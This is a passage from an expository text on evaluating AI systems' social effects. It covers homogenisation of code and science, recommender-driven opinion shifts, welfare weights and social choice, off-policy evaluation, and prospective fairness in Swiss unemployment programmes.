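Even a sound measure of similarity may capture only wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. It measured how similar the programs were in text and, separately, in apparent approach. After ChatGPT's release, the text grew more alike, but the approaches showed no significant trend. The convergence was strongest in elements such as variable names and data-loading commands, and absent in the choice of machine-learning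 algorithm.

The clearest case was the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce a result. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

Burtch suggests that programmers leave the details they don't care about to the AI and make the important choices themselves. However, contests with more AI-written code did have somewhat more similar approaches by one of Burtch's two measures, though the association was about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle also rewards entrants for finding something their rivals missed, which could itself keep approaches varied. Still, the explanation fits both studies, because Doshi and Hauser's writers took their plots from the AI. An analyst forecasting a loss of variety should therefore first ask which decisions people will hand over to the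 system.

### More productive scientists, narrower science?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a similar pattern in research. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

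The researchers measured breadth by placing papers in an embedding space and calculating the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

The research that followed from a typical AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than the research that followed from other papers, so individual AI papers did not cause the narrowing. The AI papers clustered together, apparently because researchers chose topics with plentiful data.

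Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Productive scientists may be quicker to take up AI, although the gap remained among scientists with similar early careers. The narrowing is harder to interpret because AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total and may have come on top of the research that scientists would have done anyway. If so, science as a whole covers at least as wide a range of topics as before, however tightly the AI papers cluster. Science narrows only if AI draws researchers away from other topics, which comparing AI papers with non-AI papers can't establish.

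AI can also broaden research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. They found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' explanation, since AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none.

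*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel, depending on how researchers use it. This is consistent with the narrowing, because papers, like stories, can each score higher for novelty while becoming more alike as a group.

### Opinions that move while the average stands still

A steady national result can hide large shifts within the country. Pagan and Lanzetti (2024) illustrate this with the American presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, but California, Oregon and Washington switched to the Democrats in 1964, while Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina switched to the Republicans. The example is loose because the margin of victory was far larger in 1964, but the paper's mathematical model shows the effect exactly.

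In that model, which Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) set out in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, an opinion is a number on a line, and each recommendation pulls it a little:

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

The recommender system can't observe users' opinions. It receives a reward, such as a click, which is larger the closer an item is to the user's current opinion. It keeps recommending whatever has brought the most reward so far, and at fixed intervals it tries a random item.

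In the simplest case, the system picks one random item for each user and never tries another. Each opinion then settles at a mixture of the user's original opinion, with weight s = α/(1 − β), and that item's position, with weight 1 − s. The weight s measures how stubborn people are. Suppose also that items and original opinions follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

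spread of final opinions = √(s² + (1 − s)²)

typical individual shift = (1 − s) × √2

The spread is again a standard deviation, and the typical shift is the square root of the average squared shift.

| Stubbornness s | Average opinion | Spread of opinions | Typical individual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

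A pollster would get the same results in the first row, where nobody has changed their mind, and the last, where the system has replaced everyone's opinion with the position of an item it picked at random. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated systems that keep trying new items. Large individual shifts again tended to go with small changes in the population when α was low, but this pattern weakened as people became more stubborn.

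The model proves that such masking is possible, but it doesn't show that any real recommender does it. It leaves out friends' influence on one another, and the effects in the last row cancel exactly only if the items match the original spread of opinion. Pagan and Lanzetti acknowledge that data to test the model are scarce.

The Instagram experiment provides better evidence of offsetting effects. Students valued the platform's existence at −$6 on average, which is close to zero, yet the median user valued it at $10 and 46% of users valued it negatively. Whether the gains outweigh the losses is a separate question, but an analyst who saw only the average might conclude that Instagram hardly mattered to anyone.

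Polling a new sample of people each month can't reveal individual changes that cancel out across the population. An analyst has to question the same people before and after they use a system. The analyst also has to compare how much their answers change with how much a similar group's answers change without the system, because people's answers drift even when nothing has happened to them.

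## Judging gains and losses across people

Two analysts can agree on every effect of a new feed ranking and still disagree about whether to launch it. Suppose the ranking makes most users slightly better informed and a few much lonelier. To judge whether this is an improvement, an analyst needs a measure of how well each person is doing and a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

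### How well is one person doing?

Economists usually start from choices. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, describes the standard model. Person i has a set of options Cᵢ and a utility function uᵢ that ranks them. The person's welfare Vᵢ is the highest utility within reach:

Vᵢ = max uᵢ(c), for c in Cᵢ

In the model, a new system changes welfare by changing people's options. Utility both explains what people choose and defines what is good for them, so an analyst must conclude that someone who scrolls for two hours made the best available use of the time. But people sometimes choose things they don't think are good for them, like a guest who can't stop eating potato chips.

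Considered preferences are what people would choose on reflection. Analysts usually find them by asking people questions, such as whether they want to see more posts like this one. People give up nothing by answering, so their answers may describe an idealised self. Someone also has to decide how much reflection is enough.

Reported well-being is measured by asking people how happy, anxious or satisfied they feel, so using it doesn't require assuming that they choose wisely. But one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and people want things other than a good mood. For example, someone may follow a war closely, feel worse and not regret it.

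Willingness to pay measures a preference in money. If you would be equally happy with two apples or three euros, the apples are worth three euros to you. Amounts of money are easy to add up, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one for the same benefit. Researchers often ask instead what payment people would accept to give something up. This usually produces larger figures, partly because people's budgets don't limit their answers.

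None of the choice-based measures shows whether one person is better off than another. The philosopher John Rawls therefore proposed comparing people's resources, such as health, income and civil rights, and the economist Amartya Sen proposed comparing what people are effectively able to do. For algorithms, *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) recommends a narrower version that tracks the good the decision hands out, such as loans or health.

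### What happened when people left Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) applied two of these measures to Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,743 American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100 and the mean about $180. The researchers then randomly chose some of the 61% who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

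By the first measure, Facebook was worth $31 billion to its 172 million American users over four weeks, a mean of $180 each. By the second, it did some harm, because leaving raised an index of reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. People who left gained about an hour a day and spent part of it with friends and family. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised, so even two people who cared only about democracy could disagree about whether leaving was good.

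Users may overestimate what Facebook does for them, but that can't account for most of their asking price, which fell by at most 14% after four weeks away. They may also want news and contact with others even when these don't make them happier, or fear being the only one to leave.

The two figures also describe different people. The 61% of users who asked for less than $102 can account for at most $62 of the $180 mean (0.61 × $102). Most of the $31 billion therefore comes from people who asked for too much to be included in the experiment, and nobody measured how leaving would have affected their mood.

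Later studies have not resolved the disagreement. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) studied four platforms and found that in late 2023 the average American user wanted between $78 (for X) and $101 (for Facebook) to give one up for a month. They estimated the value of each platform at between $53 billion and $215 billion a year in the United States.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on well-being, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Before the 2020 election, the researchers paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect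 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and is less than a quarter of the effect of the average psychological intervention. The Instagram effect missed the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for testing multiple outcomes. All participants had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week, so this sample also excludes the keenest users.

Studies can easily miss effects this small. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that pooled earlier experiments and found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. APS's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports that four studies by Bradley and colleagues failed to reproduce the benefits of cutting down. Leaving social media most likely improves the average person's mood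 slightly or not at all.

Two measures of how people feel can also lead to different conclusions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person, but their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so a company might not have thought to ask about loneliness. It makes sense to name the measure beforehand, because an analyst who has already seen such results can choose the measure that supports the conclusion they prefer.

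### Kasy's argument

Kasy assumes that AI systems maximise a measurable objective, which fits feeds and pricing programs well. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), Kasy extends this assumption to language models, whose training rewards a weighted mix of predicting the next word and giving answers that human raters like. Companies now use many such signals, but they still combine them into a single weighted score.

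The next premise is that people's objectives differ, so nearly everything a system does helps some people and harms others. A change that helps some people and harms nobody requires no weighing of gains against losses. But in a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, almost half of the Instagram users said they would rather the platform didn't exist, which suggests that such changes are rare for large platforms.

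This account of harm differs from Goodhart's law. When a proxy fails, the system's owner gets a result they didn't want. Kasy points out that a feed that harms teenagers while raising advertising clicks may be doing what its owner wants. Similarly, an employment agency may maximise the share of its proposed matches that end in a job, and penalise people who turn offers down. This may push skilled workers into jobs below their abilities while the agency's figures improve. A more accurate proxy for the owner's goal would not help these workers.

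Kasy then argues that any verdict for society as a whole has to trade gains against losses, and should do so openly. Economists write social welfare as a function F(V₁, …, Vₙ) of everyone's individual welfare. For small changes, the effect on the total is a weighted sum:

dF = ω₁dV₁ + ω₂dV₂ + … + ωₙdVₙ

Here dVᵢ is the effect on person i and ωᵢ is that person's *welfare weight*, the amount by which social welfare rises when person i gains one unit. Suppose a system changes three people's welfare by +6, +1 and −4. If everyone's weight is 1, the total is +3, and the system is an improvement. If the loser's weight is 3 instead, the total is 6 + 1 − 12 = −5. The total becomes negative when the loser's weight exceeds 1.75, and more data on the system's effects cannot show whether the weight should be above or below that value.

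People can disagree about whom to include in the sum. Kasy asks whether it should cover citizens, residents or all living humans, and whether it should include future generations and animals. Some moral views reject the sum altogether. A libertarian who thinks any outcome of voluntary exchange is just would reject it, as would someone who values a nation's greatness however much it harms the people in it.

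Kasy concludes that the people affected by AI should control its objectives, data and computing power. Kasy argues that companies mostly maximise profit, which limits what well-meaning managers can do, so pressure has to come from unions, journalists, courts and governments. Kasy also values self-determination for its own sake. The rest of the argument doesn't fully support control by those affected. Someone could accept that society must weigh gains against losses and still prefer to leave the weighing to an expert regulator, or think that competition disciplines companies well enough.

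### Where the weights could come from

Utilitarians give each unit of welfare the same weight, whoever receives it. That is different from giving each euro the same weight, because a euro usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Kasy notes that some work in law and economics adds up money instead, which treats a euro for a billionaire as equal to a euro for someone who is starving.

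Other people would give priority to the worse off even after measuring everything in welfare. One way is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that a gain counts for more when a person starts with less. At the extreme, a *max-min* rule counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

The rules can be compared using two cases in which the three people start at levels of 30, 15 and 8. In the first, the person at 30 gains 6 and the person at 8 loses 4. In the second, the person at 8 gains 6 and the person at 30 loses 4. The person at 15 gains 1 in both.

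| Rule | Worst-off person loses 4 | Best-off person loses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 53 → 56 | 53 → 56 |
| Sum of square roots | 12.18 → 12.00 | 12.18 → 12.84 |
| Level of the worst-off person | 8 → 4 | 8 → 14 |

The change counts as an improvement under all three rules if the best-off person bears the loss, but only under the plain sum if the worst-off person does. An analyst who knows that losses fall on people who are already well off may therefore not need to decide which rule is right.

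One well-known way to choose between such rules is to imagine picking a society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which person you will be. The economist John Harsanyi argued that you would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average, which leads back to the plain sum. Rawls argued that you would guard against ending up at the bottom. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) take a position in between in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. They score an algorithm by the average of b^α, where b is the benefit a person receives and α lies between 0 and 1. A lower α represents a more risk-averse chooser, and α = 0.5 gives the square roots in the table. The veil alone therefore doesn't determine the weights, which also depend on how much risk the chooser will accept.

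Heidari and colleagues give an example with five people. Model A gives each of them a benefit of 0.8, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Someone who cares only about equality would choose A, even though D makes four people better off and the fifth only 0.02 worse off. Heidari and colleagues' measure ranks D higher. Max-min ranks A higher because it considers only the worst-off person. The measure's family of formulas extends to negative values of α and approaches max-min as α falls, but in this example it ranks A higher only once α reaches about −64, which represents an extreme aversion to the worst outcome.

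Max-min is also the hardest rule to forecast for, because it needs a good forecast for one small group, while a plain average can stay roughly accurate despite large errors about a few individuals. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* defends Rawls's approach for algorithms but concedes that developers can hardly know, before release, how well off the worst-off people will be in the long run.

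### Fair treatment and unequal results

Computer scientists often judge algorithms by fairness tests, many of which require equal treatment for people of equal "merit". An algorithm passes one common test if the people it selects have the same average merit in every group. In hiring, merit usually means productivity. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, point out that merit here is whatever the decision-maker wants. An employer who could perfectly predict which applicants would be productive, and hired exactly those, would pass the test however unequal the resulting incomes were.

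Such a test accepts any inequality that merit explains, even if the difference in merit comes from bad schools. It covers only treatment within the algorithm, so it can reject a scheme that favours poor applicants to offset disadvantages elsewhere. Two groups can also receive equal treatment on average while people within each group fare very differently.

Kasy and Abebe propose asking what an algorithm causes. An analyst predicts whom the algorithm will select, uses potential outcomes to work out the incomes that follow for the whole population, and compares a chosen statistic with and without the algorithm. Every statistic implies welfare weights:

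| Statistic | Weight on an extra dollar for a person with income Y |
|---|---|
| Average income | 1 for everyone |
| Average of Y^γ/γ | Y^(γ−1) |
| Variance of income | about 2 × (Y − average income) |
| Gap between two groups' averages | positive in one group, negative in the other |

With γ = 0.5, a dollar for someone earning $10,000 counts twice as much as a dollar for someone earning $40,000. Aiming to reduce the variance is more dangerous, because making anyone above the average poorer then counts as progress even if nobody else gains. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies it to existing fairness methods, some of which narrow the gap between groups by making every group worse off. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) likewise warns that "fairer" results often leave people worse off than less fair ones.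 An analyst who wants to help the poor should therefore use a statistic that rises whenever anyone gains, such as the one with γ.

Fairness and equality can conflict. If a health insurer learns to predict illness more accurately, its premiums will track each customer's expected cost more closely. The insurer would then score better on many fairness tests, but sick people will pay more.

The proposal requires estimating potential outcomes, which is difficult. Kasy's version also assumes no interference, meaning that a decision about one person does not affect another person's outcome. This is doubtful when applicants compete for the same jobs.

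Kasy and Abebe also work out what welfare weights would justify the decisions an organisation has made, and treat those weights as a measure of power. A company that knowingly launches the system with effects of +6, +1 and −4 acts as if the loser's weight were below 1.75. This inference requires that the company knew about the loss, because a company that never measured it would make the same decision. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, use a similar method to find the weights implied by fairness rules.

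### Who should choose?

Many analysts would say that how to weight different people's gains and losses is a political question and not theirs to decide. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, make the related complaint that designers of recommender systems decide what counts as good for society and then test their own products against it. They want users, creators and other affected people to help set the goals and design the tests.

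This is a good reason for analysts not to choose weights alone, but leaving weights out is not neutral, because adding up dollars gives every dollar the same weight. Analysts can instead publish the effects on each group and the weight at which the conclusion changes. For example, they can tell a regulator that the launch is worthwhile only if a unit lost by one group counts for less than 1.75 units gained by the others. This leaves the political choice to the regulator and makes it hard to avoid.

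A deeper objection is that some values can't be added up. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others. Economists try to filter out distorted choices, but deciding which choices are distorted requires a moral judgement that the preferences can't supply. Preferences also omit reasons. If one group wants free speech and another wants protection from abuse, a ranking records a difference in taste and leaves out the arguments each side has that might persuade the other.

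Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with richer descriptions of what people value and why, though they acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. For now, an analyst can report these values separately or treat them as limits that no gain elsewhere may override. But a company must still decide whether to launch, and its decision will imply some trade-off among them.

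Democratic control may not produce a coherent objective either. Suppose three voters rank a chronological feed, a friends-first feed and a news-first feed:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chronological | Friends | News |
| 2 | Friends | News | Chronological |
| 3 | News | Chronological | Friends |

One majority may prefer a chronological feed to a friends feed, another the friends feed to a news feed, and a third the news feed to the chronological one. If people vote on two feeds at a time, the result then depends on the order of the votes. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one of a few reasonable-looking conditions.

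The problem is smaller when people vote on a single number, such as the weight on comments. If each voter has a favourite value and likes others less the further they are from it, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. When an objective has several weights, there may be no option that beats all the others. Ranking options by a weighted sum of people's welfare never produces a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. But it requires comparing welfare between people, which can't be done with only the individual rankings used in Arrow's theorem.

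Majority voting also ignores the size of gains and losses. A change worth +1, +1 and −4 to three people would pass by two votes to one, although it lowers the plain sum by 2. Democratic feedback and regulation also take years or decades, as Edelman and colleagues note, while a company may adjust its feed's weights every few weeks. Voters or their representatives could more realistically set limits, such as a level of harm to teenagers that no ranking may exceed, and leave those adjustments to the company.

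## Predicting effects from data collected before release

Any rule for weighing gains against losses requires estimates of both. The easiest estimates to make come from records an organisation already holds, such as a feed's logs of what it showed and how people reacted, or an employment office's files on whom it trained and who found work. These records predate the new policy, so the analyst has to infer its effects from what happened under the old one.

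Sometimes a prediction is all you need to make a decision. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. You need to know only the chance of rain, because you already know that an umbrella will keep you dry. To choose who should get job training, an employment office needs more than an accurate prediction of who will still be out of work in a year. It also needs to know how much training would change that, and for whom.

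### What has to be true of the records

An effect is *identified* if an analyst can work it out from the available data under stated assumptions. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, set out assumptions under which an employment office could forecast a new policy's effects from its old files. In the notation used here, X is the information in the files about a person, D is the office's decision, and Y(d) is the outcome the person would have under decision d.

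*Unconfoundedness* means that the files contain every common cause of the decision and the outcome. Among people with the same X, the decision is then unrelated to how they would fare under each option:

Y(d) ⊥ D | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The assumption fails if caseworkers send the keenest jobseekers on courses and nobody writes down who is keen. Those people would have found work sooner anyway, so the courses look more effective than they are. Analysts usually can't detect this problem from the files alone.

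*Overlap* means that the office has already made every decision the new policy would make, for each kind of person:

P_old(D = d | X = x) > 0 wherever P_new(D = d | X = x) > 0

Past records can be used to estimate a programme's effect on a group only if some people in the group received it and others didn't. An office that has never sent anyone over 50 on a computer course, for example, can't use its files to estimate what the course would do for them. Raji and colleagues point out that automated scoring usually breaks this condition. When software puts every patient above a cut-off into a care programme, no equally high-scoring patients remain outside it for comparison. Comparing people just above the cut-off with people just below avoids the problem, but it measures the effect only for people near the cut-off.

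*Stability* means that each decision works as well after release as before, and that the mix of people stays the same:

P_old(Y(d) | X = x) = P_new(Y(d) | X = x)

P_old(X = x) = P_new(X = x)

Conditions can change after the data is collected, even if nobody reacts to the system. *Fairness Drift* (2026) describes property valuations that stay fixed between updates while house prices change, so the valuations can become more or less fair with no change to the software. The system's own decisions can also change conditions. In the model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), decisions alter the population, so a policy chosen on old data has different costs and different fairness once in use.

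Zezulka and Genin also assume consistency, which means that the outcome on file for a person is the one that the recorded decision would produce. This normally goes with an assumption of no interference between people. If everything holds, the forecast is a sum over all kinds of person and all decisions:

P_new(Y) = Σ P_old(Y | X = x, D = d) × P_old(X = x) × P_new(D = d | X = x)

For each kind of person and each decision, the analyst multiplies the past rate of the outcome by how common such people are and by how often the new policy would make that decision. In an invented example, half of an office's jobseekers have a qualification.

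| Jobseekers | Jobless after a year if trained | Jobless after a year if not | Share trained, old policy | Share trained, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No qualification | 40% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Qualified | 25% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Both policies train a fifth of all jobseekers. Under the old policy, 43.25% are jobless after a year. The formula predicts 41% under the new policy, which the office has never tried. The analyst forecasts the gap in joblessness between women and men by applying the formula to each group separately.

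### Testing a new policy on old logs

Recommender systems often choose partly at random. If the operator records the probability of each choice, the analyst knows exactly how the system made its decisions, so hidden common causes are no longer a problem. Estimating a new policy's results from such logs is called *off-policy evaluation*.

Suppose a news site's old policy showed item B with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 impressions (occasions on which the site showed someone an item), 30 of the people who saw B were satisfied. To estimate what would happen if the site always showed B, the analyst counts each of those 30 people five times, since for every visitor who saw B there were on average four similar visitors who saw something else:

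(30 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.15

So about 15% of visitors would be satisfied. In this method, called inverse propensity scoring, the analyst multiplies each recorded outcome by the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice, divides by the old policy's probability, and averages over all impressions.

The weights matter most when the old policy treated people differently. Suppose it showed B to sports fans with probability 0.5 and to everyone else with probability 0.1, with 500 impressions for each group. B satisfied 75 of the 250 fans who saw it and 5 of the 50 others. The raw satisfaction rate is 80 out of 300, or 27%, but 250 of those 300 people were fans. Weighting gives (75/0.5 + 5/0.1)/1,000 = 0.20, or 20%, which is the correct rate for an audience that is half fans.

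The estimate becomes unstable as the old probabilities shrink. In this table, the number of impressions is fixed at 1,000 and the true satisfaction rate at 15%. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

| Old probability of showing B | Satisfied people expected in the log | Effect of one more on the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
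| 0.2 | 30 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

In the last row, about three times out of four, the log contains no satisfied viewers of B and the estimate is 0. One satisfied viewer raises it to 50%. Matching the precision of the second row would take about 100 times as many impressions. If the old policy never showed B, collecting more data from it would not help.

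Ranked feeds are usually closer to the bottom of this table than the top. There are nearly 10²⁷ ways to fill the first ten places of a feed from 500 candidate posts, so the logs will contain hardly any of the orders that a new ranking produces. Analysts then need further assumptions, such as that a reader's reaction to a post doesn't depend on the posts around it. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly studied these methods with few possible actions and good overlap.

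Comparing two similar policies is easier than evaluating one on its own. In the estimator used by *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026), a choice does not affect the estimate if both policies make it equally often, so only the differences add noise. But estimates from old logs are far less accurate than A/B tests. According to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), companies typically use these estimates to screen candidates and leave the final decision to a live test.

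Chatbots are an extreme case because almost every answer is unique and so had a tiny probability of being generated. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes recording a second answer that the chatbot could have given, along with the relative probability of the two. If one answer is friendlier, the user saw either that one or the other at random, with known odds. Each conversation is therefore an experiment on one person, and a weighted average over many of them estimates the effect of friendlier answers without any data on who the users are. Friendlier answers may also be longer or less exact, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. A company that made its chatbot friendlier would probably get the same differences, so this combined effect may be the one it needs to know.

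All these methods can estimate effects only on recorded outcomes. Logs of clicks and session lengths, for example, can't show whether a friendlier chatbot makes people lonelier.

### Unemployment in Switzerland

Most fairness tests examine a model's predictions on past data. Zezulka and Genin propose *prospective fairness*, which compares inequality in people's actual outcomes before a system's release with the inequality likely after it. They argue that nobody can call a risk score fair without knowing how it will be used. For example, one employment office may train the people most likely to stay unemployed, while another may give up on them. They also cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a score which passes certain common fairness tests on past data must fail them after release, because decisions based on the score change the outcomes.

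They tested their approach on Swiss records from 2003, which cover 100,120 registered unemployed people aged 24 to 55. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the language regions assigned people to programmes differently. They also excluded people who had found work before a programme would have started, because counting them as "no programme" would make having no programme look more effective than it is. That left 64,296 people. They trained the models on half of them and ran the simulations on the other 32,148. Long-term unemployment, meaning 12 months without work after the start of a programme, affected 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men.

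Zezulka and Genin first estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk. Vocational training and computer courses cut it by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Job-search programmes raised it by about 3 points, yet they accounted for 70% of all programme places.

Next, they simulated two ways of using a risk score. The first followed practice in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and gave priority to the people at highest risk. The second followed an Austrian proposal to concentrate on people with middling prospects, on the theory that training does little for the rest. They tried assigning people to programmes at random, and also assigning each person to the programme with the best estimated effect that still had room. The table gives long-term unemployment rates in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

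| Policy | Everyone | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2003 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 |
| Flemish queue, random programme | 40.0 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 3.6 |
| Flemish queue, best programme | 38.6 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Austrian queue, best programme | 38.6 | 40.5 | 37.1 | 3.4 |
| Flemish queue, best programme, five times the places | 34.6 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 |

The argument for the Austrian proposal is that it is efficient, but in the simulation it reduced unemployment no more than the Flemish approach did. Choosing the right programme for each person mattered much more than the order of people in the queue.

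The assumption of no hidden common causes is fairly believable because the files include caseworkers' judgements of how employable each client was. The stability assumption is more doubtful when programmes grow fivefold, since a course may help its graduates mainly at the expense of other applicants. Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The simulation seems to use the same estimates to choose programmes and to score the results, which favours programmes whose estimated effects are high by chance. The gains from "best programme" are therefore probably too large, and differences of a tenth or two of a point mean little.

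### Why "fair" scores kept the gap open

Zezulka and Genin repeated the simulations with scores adjusted to pass two standard fairness tests. *Statistical parity* requires the scores to have the same distribution for women and men. *Equal opportunity* requires the model to flag equal shares of the women and the men who become long-term unemployed. Both adjustments left a wider gender gap than the unadjusted scores did. Under equal opportunity, with the Flemish queue and the best programmes, the gap was 4.1 points instead of 3.2, slightly wider than under actual practice. With five times as many places, it was 3.0 instead of 0.9.

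The women in these records were at higher risk than the men, and the unadjusted scores were roughly accurate. Adjusting women's scores to be closer to men's therefore underestimated the women's risk. Because people with higher scores got help sooner, the adjustment gave women lower priority. Women and men then got roughly equal numbers of places on the effective courses and improved by similar amounts, so the original gap remained.

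Accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because all three versions were correct about 64% of the time. The versions that did less for women would have scored better on the fairness tests.

According to the abstract, the adjustments also undermined efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall, but in the paper's tables the overall rate was 38.6% with or without them. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the equal-opportunity adjustment left about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men long-term unemployed. Whether that counts as harm depends on how much weight someone gives to closing the gap.

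A designer who wants to limit inequality can constrain a policy's outcomes. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) requires the gap between two groups' average scores to stay below a chosen limit after the policy takes effect. In its model, the scores describe people's circumstances and are not predictions. The designer has to forecast the policy's effects to apply this constraint, so if the forecast is wrong, the actual gap may exceed the limit.

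### Will anyone follow the advice?

Past outcomes and the mix of jobseekers come from the files, but the formula also requires the rate at which each kind of person will get each programme under the new policy. Zezulka and Genin had to assume these rates. Their random and best assignments represent caseworkers who are very bad and very good at picking programmes.

Swiss employment offices had already tested something close to the "best programme" policy. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a trial in which a random half of the caseworkers in several offices were given software to help them choose a suitable programme for each client. They could ignore it, and largely did. J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers, puts the sample at 35,390 jobseekers in its summary, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*,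 and adds that the software had no effect on which programmes caseworkers chose. A forecast that assumed caseworkers would follow the software's advice would have predicted a large gain that did not occur.

Raji and colleagues want evaluators to separate a system's effect on decisions from the effect of those decisions on people. Suppose a tool changes the decision for 10% of jobseekers, and each changed decision lowers that person's risk of long-term unemployment by 11 percentage points. The overall rate then falls by 1.1 percentage points. If caseworkers ignore the tool, the rate does not fall, however accurate the predictions are. Evaluators can often estimate the effect of a decision from old records, but those records rarely show how staff will react to a tool they have never seen. Organisations may not publish this information even after release. For example, New York City has published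 extensive evaluations of the tool that scores defendants awaiting trial, but not how decisions to release defendants vary with the score.

Staff may also have good reasons to ignore a tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study found that the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Nurses who get that many alerts may stop responding to them.

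### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reject predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of the most consequential in detail. They make seven objections to the practice and found at least partial evidence for each objection in all eight cases.

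| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student whom a model expects to drop out may simply be moving to another city |
| The target is a poor stand-in for the real goal | Tools that should predict crime predict arrests |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some areas that use one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
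| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If reoffending rates differ between groups, a well-calibrated score can't give both the same rate of false alarms |
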